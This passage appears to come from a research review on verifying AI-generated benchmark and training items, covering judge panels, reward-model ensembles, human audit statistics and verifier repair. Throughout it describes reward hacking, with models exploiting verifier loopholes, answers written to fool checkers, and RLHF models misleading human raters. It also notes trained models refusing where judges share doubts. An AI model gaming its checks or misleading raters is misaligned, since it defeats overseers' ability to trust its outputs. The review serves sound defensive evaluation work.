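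Across six scoring tasks with 11 to 20 small judges, CARE's error was on average 13 per cent lower than majority voting's, and up to 26.8 per cent lower. CARE was also the most accurate method on five of six tasks with two possible verdicts. That count uses the better of CARE's two versions on each task, and one of the versions did worse than majority voting on three of the tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges six kinds of answer with no content, such as the single word "Solution". Majority voting accepted between 44 and 67 per cent of them, which shows how little a large panel can help when its judges share the same weakness. CARE rejected every answer of two kinds, but accepted 37 to 50 per cent for the other four.

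CARE's main assumption is that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If the presence of a confident worked solution influences the scores even more, CARE could wrongly identify that factor as quality. Training could make this more likely by filling the pool with confident but faulty items. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor is quality when the assumption is doubtful.

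Other methods estimate how accurate each judge is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 verifiers to choose among answers. Weights learned from complete labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but accuracy fell by about 20 per cent when only 1 per cent of the labels were available. The paper's method, Weaver, therefore infers each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others, and it did considerably better than a plain average. But it assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, given the correct verdict. Judges that share a weakness tend to agree when they are wrong, so such a method can overestimate their accuracy and give them too much weight.

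Kohli's results are less encouraging. The best stable method closed only 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. This does not directly contradict the CARE results, because Kohli did not test CARE, used stronger judges, and used a different measure. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested either approach in reinforcement learning, where the generator would adapt to the new weights.

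### Majority, unanimity and the lowest score

The simplest choice is how many judges must accept an item. The table uses three judges that each accept 95 per cent of valid drafts and 10 per cent of faulty ones, with 80 per cent of drafts valid, as in the earlier calculations. It assumes that the judges reject valid drafts independently, and compares independent false positives with the shared blind spot described above, which covers 5 per cent of faulty drafts. In the last column, optimisation has lowered the valid share to 50 per cent and moved 40 per cent of faulty drafts into the blind spot.

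| Rule | Valid drafts accepted | Faulty share of accepted items, independent errors | Faulty share, shared blind spot | Faulty share, blind spot after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 31% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 29% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 32% |

Requiring the judges to be unanimous is extremely effective when their errors are independent, though it rejects 14 per cent of the valid drafts. If the judges share a blind spot, it rejects just as many valid drafts, but the share of invalid drafts among those accepted is no lower than under a majority vote. After optimisation, none of the three rules helps much.

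Requiring unanimity loses the largest share of valid items on hard questions. If three independent judges each rejected 49 per cent of hard valid items, the rate used earlier, unanimity would keep only 13 per cent of them, while a majority vote would keep 52 per cent. Real judges probably wrongly reject many of the same hard items, so the loss from requiring unanimity would be smaller.

Requiring unanimity is the same as accepting an item only if its lowest score passes a threshold. The lowest score can also be used as a reward or to rank candidates, and researchers tested this with reward models before judges were common. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty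 for disagreement. A larger reward model provided the reference reward.

When 25 per cent of the training labels were wrong, picking the best of up to 12,500 answers by average score eventually lowered the reference reward. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented this. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gains.

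Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Panels of five reward models were more robust than single ones, especially if each member came from a separate pretraining run. Taking the panel's lowest score worked less well than taking the average or median. All the panels still rewarded some flaws. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and models trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. Every member of the panel gave these outputs high scores, so no rule for combining the scores could have detected the flaws.

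Later work reduced the computation that panels need and explained this limit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three reward models with one model that has three output layers, and largely avoids the decline seen with a single reward model. Since the three outputs share nearly all their weights, they probably also share many errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes independent errors, so training with a panel of unbiased reward models gets closer to the right result as the panel grows. If the members share a bias, training converges just as reliably on outputs that suit the bias.

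### Panels as reward and panels as checks

A panel that supplies the reward acts as a single verifier, so training does not discourage a fault that the whole panel misses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a related effect in models trained to answer questions. When judges share a doubt about certain answers, training turns that doubt into refusals by the model, and using a jury does not prevent this. Once a panel has supplied the reward, its approval is also not independent evidence that the items are sound.

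A panel used only for checking does not put this pressure on the generator, but agreement among its judges can still mislead. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether AI agents had taken improper shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. In a small set of deliberately difficult cases that people also labelled, the two judges agreed with each other on 23, but the human labels matched their verdict on only 18 of those. Agreement between two leading models from different companies is therefore weak evidence on hard cases, though this sample can't be used to estimate how often the judges are wrong in general. Mahmoud and colleagues, who also kept their three-model panel out of training, treat it as a stronger reference and not as the truth.

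A developer with four judges could use three for the reward and hold out the fourth. The best one to hold out is the judge that catches the most faulty items that the other three accept. To find it, the developer needs items that people have already labelled, including faulty ones that resemble the trained generator's output. A held-out judge that accepts the same faulty items as the other three adds almost nothing as a check, even if a different company made it.

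## Human audits of accepted items

When every judge misses a fault, only a person reading the item can find it. Nobody can read thousands of items closely, so developers have people read a sample and use the results to estimate how many of the rest are faulty.

### Drawing the sample

The audit sample should come from the finished benchmark, after the last filter. In the earlier worked example, 2.6 per cent of the items the verifier accepted were faulty. The developer then kept mainly the items that models failed, which raised the faulty share to 19.1 per cent. An audit between these two steps would have underestimated the share of faulty items in the finished benchmark.

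As in the experiment outlined earlier, the readers should solve each question before they see the key, and they should not know the verifier's verdict, since a strong model's approval may make them less critical. Everything in a finished benchmark has passed, so the developer can hide the verdict by mixing in rejected drafts and leaving them out of the estimate. Two people should read each item separately.

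Auditing a sample does little to remove faulty items from the benchmark. If readers find five faulty items and the developer deletes them, the items nobody read are as faulty as before. If the developer changes the filter, they need a fresh sample to estimate the new share of faulty items.

### From five faults to an interval

The *BenchBench* audit found fatal flaws in 5 of 146 items, or 3.4 per cent. Another 146 items from the same source might easily have included two with fatal flaws, or nine. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

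The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. It works badly when faults are rare, and if the readers find none, the interval has no width at all. Wilson's formula avoids this. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of items and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If an audit finds 5 faults in 146 items, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fault rate runs from 1.5 to 7.8 per cent. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, that would correspond to between 15 and 78 faulty ones.

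The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for readers' mistakes, and it applies only to the pool the sample came from, which included items the filter had flagged. The sample contained 22 to 25 items from each of six question writers. Two writers had two faulty items each, one had one, and three had none. These results can't be used to rank the writers, because even a set of 25 items with no faults is compatible with a fault rate of 11 per cent. They also can't show whether the filter removes more items from the writers whose questions people fault more often, because the correlation was 0.46 with an interval from −0.57 to 1.

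### How a clean sample can miss a bad region

If the true fault rate is r, the chance that n random items are all clean is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a random sample of 150 items is clean, the upper limit on the benchmark's fault rate is 2 per cent. But only about 15 of those items come from the hardest tenth of the benchmark, and 15 clean items allow a fault rate there of about 18 per cent. That would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate, so it is consistent with the 2 per cent limit. In RankJudge, the problems that readers found were concentrated among the hardest pairs, and hard items often decide how the best models rank.

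A developer can get a better answer from the same amount of reading by sampling hard items more heavily. Suppose the readers find nine faults in 60 items from the hardest tenth and one fault in 90 items from the rest. The fault rates are 15 and 1.1 per cent. Weighting these rates by group size gives 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1.1, or about 2.5 per cent for the whole benchmark. Dividing ten faults by 150 items would give 6.7 per cent, which is far too high because hard items are overrepresented. If all 60 hard items had been clean, the limit for the hardest tenth would have been 5 per cent instead of 18.

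Dividing a benchmark by topic and question format, as well as by difficulty, is useful because a blind spot may affect only one topic or format. Measured difficulty can also be misleading, because questions look easy when the tested models make the same mistake as the answer key.

### What three audits covered and cost

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents 959 multiple-choice questions that test whether misleading passages draw models away from answers they know. Each question has a passage that supports the right answer, a true passage about another year, place or entity, and a false passage. Two language models screened the candidates, and a person decided what to do with those they flagged. Once the set was final, the researchers gave 150 items to six people who had not helped to build it. Two of them read each item, and both readers passed the item in 149 of the 150 cases.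 The exception was a question about Jamie Elliott whose passages named James Harry Elliott, who may not be the same man.

The sample included 15 items from each of two groups of 200 questions about minimum wages. The readers found no faults in these 30 items, but the upper limit on the fault rate for each group is again 18 per cent. The true rate is probably much lower, because fixed templates produced these items from official records and the screening models flagged none of them. The faulty item came from a group of 192, of which the readers had checked 50. Weighting the groups by size lowers the estimated fault rate from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent.

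These figures don't fully measure validity. The readers saw the keyed answers, assumed the source facts were correct, and checked whether the three passages followed the design, so an item could pass even if its source was wrong.

Other items take much longer to check. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated tasks to train AI agents that search the web and write reports. Each task with checkable answers comes with a tree of criteria and a program that applies them. A single task can have more than 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of code, and takes over an hour to inspect. Ten people inspected 100 of these tasks on four aspects, and 97 to 100 per cent passed on each. One question omitted a condition that its criteria required, as Mira's did. One criterion had an answer written into it, and two programs enforced requirements that were not in the criteria. If these faults were in four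 different tasks, 4 per cent of the tasks were faulty (interval 1.6 to 9.8 per cent).

An earlier check of 50 programs had found more problems. Six departed from their criteria or applied them badly, and two did not run properly. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to later selection, which kept a task for this training set only if another model had earned full marks on it. The 864 tasks that model never solved went into a separate set for reinforcement learning, which the audit did not sample. Faults are likely to be more common there, because no model can earn full marks on an impossible task. A benchmark developer who audited the solved items and published the unsolved ones would be making a worse mistake.

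Inspection time limits how strong a claim a developer can support. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of items are faulty, readers need to check about 300 items and find no faults. With two readers per item, that takes 600 hours in total if each reading takes an hour, or 50 hours if it takes five minutes.

Truong and colleagues used experts to find faulty benchmark items, not to estimate how common they are. They collected the answers of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. For each item, they measured whether the models that got it right also tended to get the other items right. Experts then read the 50 items with the weakest or most negative correlations. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty. In GSM8K, the expert found 16 faults that an earlier revision had missed.

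| Audit | Items read | How researchers chose them | Faulty items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BenchBench* | 146 | Spread across writers and quality levels | 5 | 1.5–7.8% |
| *MISLEADQA* | 150 | Random within five groups | 1 | 0.1–3.7% |
| *QUEST*, checkable tasks | 100 | Random, from solved tasks only | 4 | 1.6–9.8% |
| Truong and colleagues | 50 per benchmark | Most suspicious first | Up to 42 | Not applicable |

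The intervals in the table were calculated without accounting for the grouping of the samples. The last row has no interval because its items were chosen for looking suspicious, so their fault rate can't be used to estimate the rate in the rest of the benchmark. A targeted search is still better than random sampling for finding items to repair, because a random sample of 50 items from a benchmark with 5 per cent faulty items would contain only two or three faulty ones.

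Readers' ability to detect errors also depends on what they see and know. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 invalid. In all but about two of these, the scorer rejected correct answers. A reader who saw only the question and the answer key would have missed nearly all of these problems. In a Thai exam, a scanning error had changed an answer option from seven to three, because the two Thai numerals look alike. A native speaker reviewed that benchmark, and the researchers note that people who don't know the language well often can't see its ambiguities, even with translation tools.

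### Why high agreement can mean little

The two *BenchBench* readers agreed on 97.3 per cent of items but on only one of the five flaws. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32.

The two readers raised six flags in 292 verdicts, a rate of about 2 per cent. If each had flagged 2 per cent of items at random, they would have agreed about 96 per cent of the time, because both would have passed almost everything. They agreed about 97.3 per cent of the time, which is 1.3 points above chance, or about a third of the 4 points possible.

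In *MISLEADQA* the two measures differ even more. One reader flagged a single item and the other flagged none, so agreement was 99.3 per cent but alpha works out at zero. If the second reader had flagged the same item, alpha would have been 1. Wang, Chu and colleagues left alpha out because it is unstable when nearly all verdicts are the same. That is a fair reason, but high percentage agreement is no better evidence that the readers can recognise faults. Developers should publish how many items both readers flagged, how many only one flagged and how many neither flagged, so that anyone can calculate either measure.

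### Correcting for the verifier's errors

Since reading is expensive, a developer might prefer to let the verifier judge every draft and then correct the total for its known errors. Let a be the share of drafts it accepts. This share consists of valid drafts that pass and faulty drafts that pass:

a = vT + (1 − v)F.

Solving for the valid share gives

v = (a − F) / (T − F).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges and give an interval that accounts for uncertainty in a, T and F. They show that the estimate remains correct when the valid share changes, as long as T and F stay the same.

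Optimisation can break that condition. In the earlier example, it raised F from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowered the acceptance rate to 67.5 per cent (a = 0.675). With T = 0.95 and the original F, the formula estimates that 68 per cent of drafts are valid. With the new F, it gives the true share, 50 per cent. The error is worse for the accepted items. The developer would calculate that 5 per cent of them are faulty, when almost 30 per cent are. In the variant where F rose to 0.61 and the acceptance rate stayed at 78 per cent, the formula with the old F would still give the original 80 per cent as the share of valid drafts.

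Error rates can differ between generators even if nobody has trained them against the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Youden's J, which is T − F, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because dividing by a small J magnifies sampling error.

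Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates stay the same outside the sample on which they were measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different peer reviews were similar. It measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs, used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and listed the assumption as a limitation. The assumption is much riskier when a generator has been learning what the judge accepts.

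The formula is also useless on a finished benchmark. Every item has passed, so a is 1, and with T = 0.95 and F = 0.1 the estimated valid share is an impossible 106 per cent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure in a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions. The judge reported no faults in one batch, and the paper concludes that, without independent human data, such a result puts no limit on the true fault rate.

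A developer therefore has to measure T and F on drafts from the optimised generator, so people have to label those drafts. It may be better to skip the correction and count how many of the labelled drafts are valid. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction gives a more precise estimate than counting, for the same number of labels. If the verifier can judge an unlimited number of drafts, the corrected estimate in the example has about half the variance of the count for the original verifier and generator, but almost twice the variance after optimisation. On human preference data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' responses, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile. Having people read accepted items is the most direct use of their time for learning how many of those items are faulty.

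### Readers as fallible verifiers

People also flag sound items by mistake and overlook some kinds of fault. Suppose that the two *BenchBench* readers each found three faulty items, one of which both found. Each reader then caught one third of the faults the other found. If each caught one third of all faults, independently of the other, together they would miss four ninths of them. The five faults they found would then imply a total of about nine, which would raise the estimated fault rate from 3.4 to 6.2 per cent. One shared item is very weak evidence for this calculation, and some of the flags may have been wrong. But two readers are also likely to miss the same subtle faults, in which case nine would be too low.

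It is less clear whether a generator can learn to exploit human readers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people are predicted to prefer. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After training, the models were more convincing but no more accurate. Wen and colleagues report that people's false-positive rate rose by 24.1 per cent on the questions and 18.3 per cent on the programs.

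A later review of the code casts doubt on this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. In the programming task, for instance, the reward depended on only the two easiest tests for each problem. Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims, but a result from one setting doesn't show that people are safe from this kind of exploitation. Neither study tested people who were auditing benchmark questions.

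A developer can measure the readers' error rate by planting items with known faults in the sample. If the readers catch 14 of 20 planted faults and raise no false alarms, their catch rate is 70 per cent, and an observed fault rate of 3.4 per cent is corrected to 4.9 per cent. The planted faults have to resemble those the optimised generator produces, because readers who catch every arithmetic error may still miss an underspecified question, such as a probability problem that doesn't say whether the ball goes back in the bag.

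## Repairing and testing the verifier

When an audit keeps finding the same fault, such as a missing condition, deleting the faulty items doesn't stop the verifier from accepting more items like them. The developer has to repair the verifier as well.

A repaired verifier can work on a fixed set of examples and still fail once a generator adapts to it. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found only seven that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Apart from R-Quest's validity check, the training tests in the table used models that answer questions rather than write them.

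| Measure | Tested during training? |
|---|---|
| Retraining a judge on its failures | Yes, with one judge and one trained model |
| Giving part of the judgement to a program | Only within a larger system; its separate effect is known from fixed examples |
| Trying known good and bad cases on the verifier | Only with simple search programs |
| Screening tests that a model wrote | No |
| Using exact mathematical checks as the reward | Yes, followed by a human audit |
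| Adding missing checks to AppWorld and WorkArena | No |
| Using a trusted check at intervals | Yes, on arithmetic with planted errors |

### Retraining a judge on its failures

The most direct repair is to collect faulty outputs that the judge accepted, label them as faulty, and train the judge on them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the number of false positives during training, averaged over ten runs, from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the average of 655. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two sets of problems.

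A new search then found other failures, which the retrained judges accepted at rates of 8.75 to 31 per cent. Retraining had fixed enough weaknesses for those runs, but a longer run or a more capable generator might find the rest. A developer should therefore search for new failures after each repair.

The retraining examples should include sound questions that closely resemble the faulty ones. If every question about drawing balls is labelled faulty, the judge may learn to reject any question on that topic. Mira's question could appear twice, once as written and once with the words "without putting the first one back" added.

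A verifier's accuracy on fixed examples can be a poor guide to its value in training, so switching to a more accurate one may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a learned answer checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

### Giving part of the judgement to a program

A persuasive explanation can sway a language model acting as judge, but it has no effect on a program that compares two values. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs in training models that answer questions about images. Each assessment is split into criteria. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model judges the other criteria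 by itself.

To see what the program contributed, they built 1,000 bad responses of four kinds and measured how often the verifier gave undeserved credit.

| Kind of response | With the program | Without the program | With the program, but correct value shown to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
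| Written to fool the verifier | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

All three versions were about 95 per cent accurate on ordinary responses, so testing accuracy on these responses alone would not have revealed the difference. The last column shows that the program helps only if the language model isn't given the correct value. Otherwise the model may copy that value instead of extracting the answer from the response, and the program then compares the correct value with itself.

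The gains are modest, and the full system gave undeserved credit to 18 per cent of the responses written to fool it, because a language model still does the extraction. Yu and colleagues also used the full system to train models, and these scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models rewarded only for their final answers. But the two rewards differed in several ways, so this does not show how much the program helped during training.

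Other programs close a single loophole, as Gaia2's added style check did. In a set of logic puzzles that Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. The models learned to list the labels instead, and one model did so on up to 74 per cent of the hard puzzles. A verifier that tested answers on altered puzzles with the same logical structure kept the proxy and reference rewards almost equal during training.

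A program can only check what someone has written down formally. Gupta and Joshi make this point about Lean, which checks every step of a mathematical proof but not whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. One audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Lean could certify 25/64 as the answer to Mira's question if someone wrote in the formal version that she puts the ball back.

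### Trying known good and known bad cases

Before training starts, a developer can run the verifier on cases whose correct verdict is known. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to find where it fails. Ray wrote checkers with common mistakes, such as accepting any response whose first number is correct, and stricter versions for comparison. The flawed checkers accepted 83 per cent of wrong mathematics answers, 87 per cent of wrong commands to software tools, and 56 per cent of wrong programs.

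The strict versions accepted none, which is unsurprising because they were designed to fix those mistakes, and Ray notes that the result covers only the generated cases. It is more useful to know how much each fix helped. The flawed mathematics checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter comparison of numbers removed the rest. For tool commands, eliminating all 437 false positives took five added checks.

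A verifier can also get a perfect score on bad cases for the wrong reason. One public tool rejected all 80 wrong commands in a test, but only because it couldn't read any of them. The test included no correct commands, so the tool's false-positive rate of zero doesn't show whether it can distinguish correct commands from wrong ones.

Ray didn't train a language model, but ran two simple search procedures against the checkers. With the flawed mathematics checker, one procedure earned 97 per cent of the possible reward, though only 15 per cent of its answers were right. With the strict checker, both figures were 76 per cent.

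Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found serious mistakes in verifiers that researchers already use. To measure how well language models write verifiers for agent tasks, they first had to make sure their own reference verifiers worked. They ran each one on cases with known labels and repeated the runs to see whether the verdicts changed. They also made sure the cases would expose a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution. Finally, they removed or altered individual checks in each verifier. If no verdict changed, the cases were not testing that check.

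This audit excluded 45 of 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It excluded 35 of those 37 because the verifier counted skipped tests as passed. In three programming tasks, an empty test report earned full credit, an error that a developer could have found by submitting a solution that does nothing. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the audit would not reveal a mistake made by both the verifier and the person who labelled the cases.

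### Tests that reject correct answers

The 19 language models that Yin and colleagues tested mostly made the opposite error, rejecting valid solutions. Their verifiers rejected 79 to 96 per cent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 per cent of valid ones. In the records that allowed a breakdown, 88 to 96 per cent of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case.

The models could test their verifiers while writing them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers to see why testing had not helped. In eight cases, the model had tried only solutions that fitted its own mistaken rule. In the other eight, it had never got a correct solution to pass but submitted the verifier anyway.

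The same problem appears when models write tests for programs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models of different sizes to judge whether programs were correct and, separately, to write tests for them. The models in the main comparison were fairly good judges, but their tests accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs. In a closer study of one model, 70 per cent of its test suites ran properly but specified wrong outputs. Letting models reason before writing the tests narrowed the gap between judging and test-writing for Claude Opus but not for GPT-5.1.

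One way to screen test suites is to discard any that reject a known-correct program. This cut the false rejection rate from 58–92 per cent to about 5 per cent or less, but only 5 to 39 per cent of the suites passed the screen, and for the weakest model a quarter of those accepted everything. Suites should therefore be screened with known-wrong programs as well.

Many of the discarded suites could be saved because the models had mostly chosen good inputs and miscalculated the expected outputs. Chen and colleagues kept the inputs and replaced each wrong output with the one a known-correct program produced. This raised the share of usable suites from 21 to 69 per cent for one model and roughly tenfold for the weakest. The repaired suites rejected no more than 6 per cent of other correct programs and still caught at least 94 per cent of wrong ones.

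Overly strict tests do more harm when they score a published item than when they serve as a filter, because they then mark correct answers wrong. Screening them requires a solution known to be correct, but a benchmark generator often writes the solution itself. If that solution assumes that Mira puts the ball back, the repair would write 25/64 into the tests as the correct answer.

Answer keys meant to list every acceptable answer have a similar weakness, because a reviewer has no entry to question when an answer is missing. Models reviewing such keys noticed deliberately added wrong answers six to seven times as often as deliberately removed correct ones. Chen and colleagues also used model-written keys to compute the reward in training. On a task where they could compute the complete key, models trained with the model-written keys were on average 1.9 points less accurate than models trained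 with the complete key. They were less accurate in all six pairs of runs.

### Testing the marking criteria

Since a better judge can't repair a faulty rubric, developers need to test the rubric too. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics that 11 language models had written for questions the supplied documents cannot answer. One question asked for the exact probability that a drug prevents Covid-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. The rubric gave full marks on prevention for "0.0%", although a lack of evidence doesn't show that the drug has no effect.

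For each rubric, a second model wrote an answer designed to score well, and a judge marked it alongside an honest answer. The rubric failed if the designed answer scored at least as high as the honest one and a final checking model found unsupported claims in the designed answer. On a set of 150 questions, 8 to 26 per cent of the rubrics failed, depending on which model wrote them.

Models told to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence still often wrote ones that failed. On 45 questions chosen because rubrics often failed on them, the failure rates of three models fell from 36 to 22 per cent, from 42 to 36 per cent and from 67 to 49 per cent. The first two drops could be due to chance. Rubrics based on the researchers' own notes about which claims the evidence supports never failed, but the final check used the same notes, which gave these rubrics an advantage.

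The choice of final checking model affected the failure rate more than the instruction did. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed, the failure rate rose from 33.3 to 75.6 per cent. Developers testing a repair should therefore use the same final check before and after the repair, and have people examine a sample of the check's verdicts.

### Exact checks with and without gaps

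Training against a verifier written by a language model does not always lead to exploitation. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) turned true theorems into false claims by removing a condition, then trained models to disprove them. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. For each claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program that checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and breaks the conclusion.

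These programs provided the reward. One of the researchers then judged 177 outputs from models at different stages of training. Of the 101 that the programs had accepted, 99 were valid, and Zouak and colleagues found no sign that the models were exploiting the verifiers. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the share of accepted outputs that were invalid is 0.5 to 6.9 per cent. Only one person checked the outputs, and the sample mixed outputs from different kinds of training, so the check could have missed a small increase in exploitation late in a run.

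Having a separate program for each claim may have helped. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that a model can learn little from a gap in one program unless Gemini left the same gap in many others.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) reports gaps in programs that check AI agents. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send a payment request to each colleague who hasn't paid for a dinner. The verifier confirms that each colleague received one but doesn't count the requests, so it also passes an agent that asks the same colleague twice. Abrich repeated the last data-changing action of a correct run in each of 48 tasks, and 39 of the altered runs passed. In 33 of these, the repeat added no recorded change. The other six, all variants of two task designs, were confirmed false positives because the repeat created an unwanted duplicate.

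WorkArena, which tests agents on office software, includes a check for changes that nobody requested. Its warning is stored in the web page and usually disappears when the agent submits the form. When the verifier ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

The repairs were small. Once AppWorld's tests counted the new records, they rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. With WorkArena's warning stored outside the page, its verifier rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones in a further test.

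Zouak and colleagues examined what trained models produced, whereas Abrich read the verifiers' code and edited correct runs by hand to expose gaps. A search like Abrich's might find gaps in the mathematical verifiers too. Agents trained on AppWorld might never exploit the duplicate requests, but they could discover them by accident. In 29 of 249 published runs that created a payment request, the agent made the same request call twice. All 29 runs failed, so none benefited from the gap.

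The tasks also differ in how completely a program can check correctness. A counterexample has to meet a short list of conditions, whereas an agent has to do what was asked and change nothing else. Benchmark questions are more like the agent tasks, because a program can easily confirm that a question includes units and a worked solution, but not that it includes everything a solver needs.

### Using a trusted check now and then

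If a reliable verifier takes more resources to run than a flawed one, a developer can use the reliable one for only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments by switching to the exact checker at regular intervals. When they used it every ten steps, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. That interval only slightly slowed a collapse, but using the exact checker every two steps prevented it.

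In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but they also calculated correctly. The flawed checker then accepted every response, so the models learned only from the training steps that used the exact checker.

Checking half of all steps is a lot of work if a person does the trusted check. The arithmetic runs lasted 500 steps, with 256 outputs per step. At five minutes per output, checking every tenth step would take about 1,070 hours (12,800 outputs), and checking every second step would take about 5,300 hours.

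It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to question writing. A response can include the word "python" and still give the right sum, but a question that omits a necessary condition is invalid. Each trusted check would therefore penalise the omission, while the flawed verifier would keep rewarding it between checks. The arithmetic experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

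Choosing carefully what to check may reduce the amount of checking needed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models trained on their own majority answers. Supplying correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. A developer could ask people to check the questions on which a panel of judges disagrees, though this would miss any fault that the whole panel accepts.
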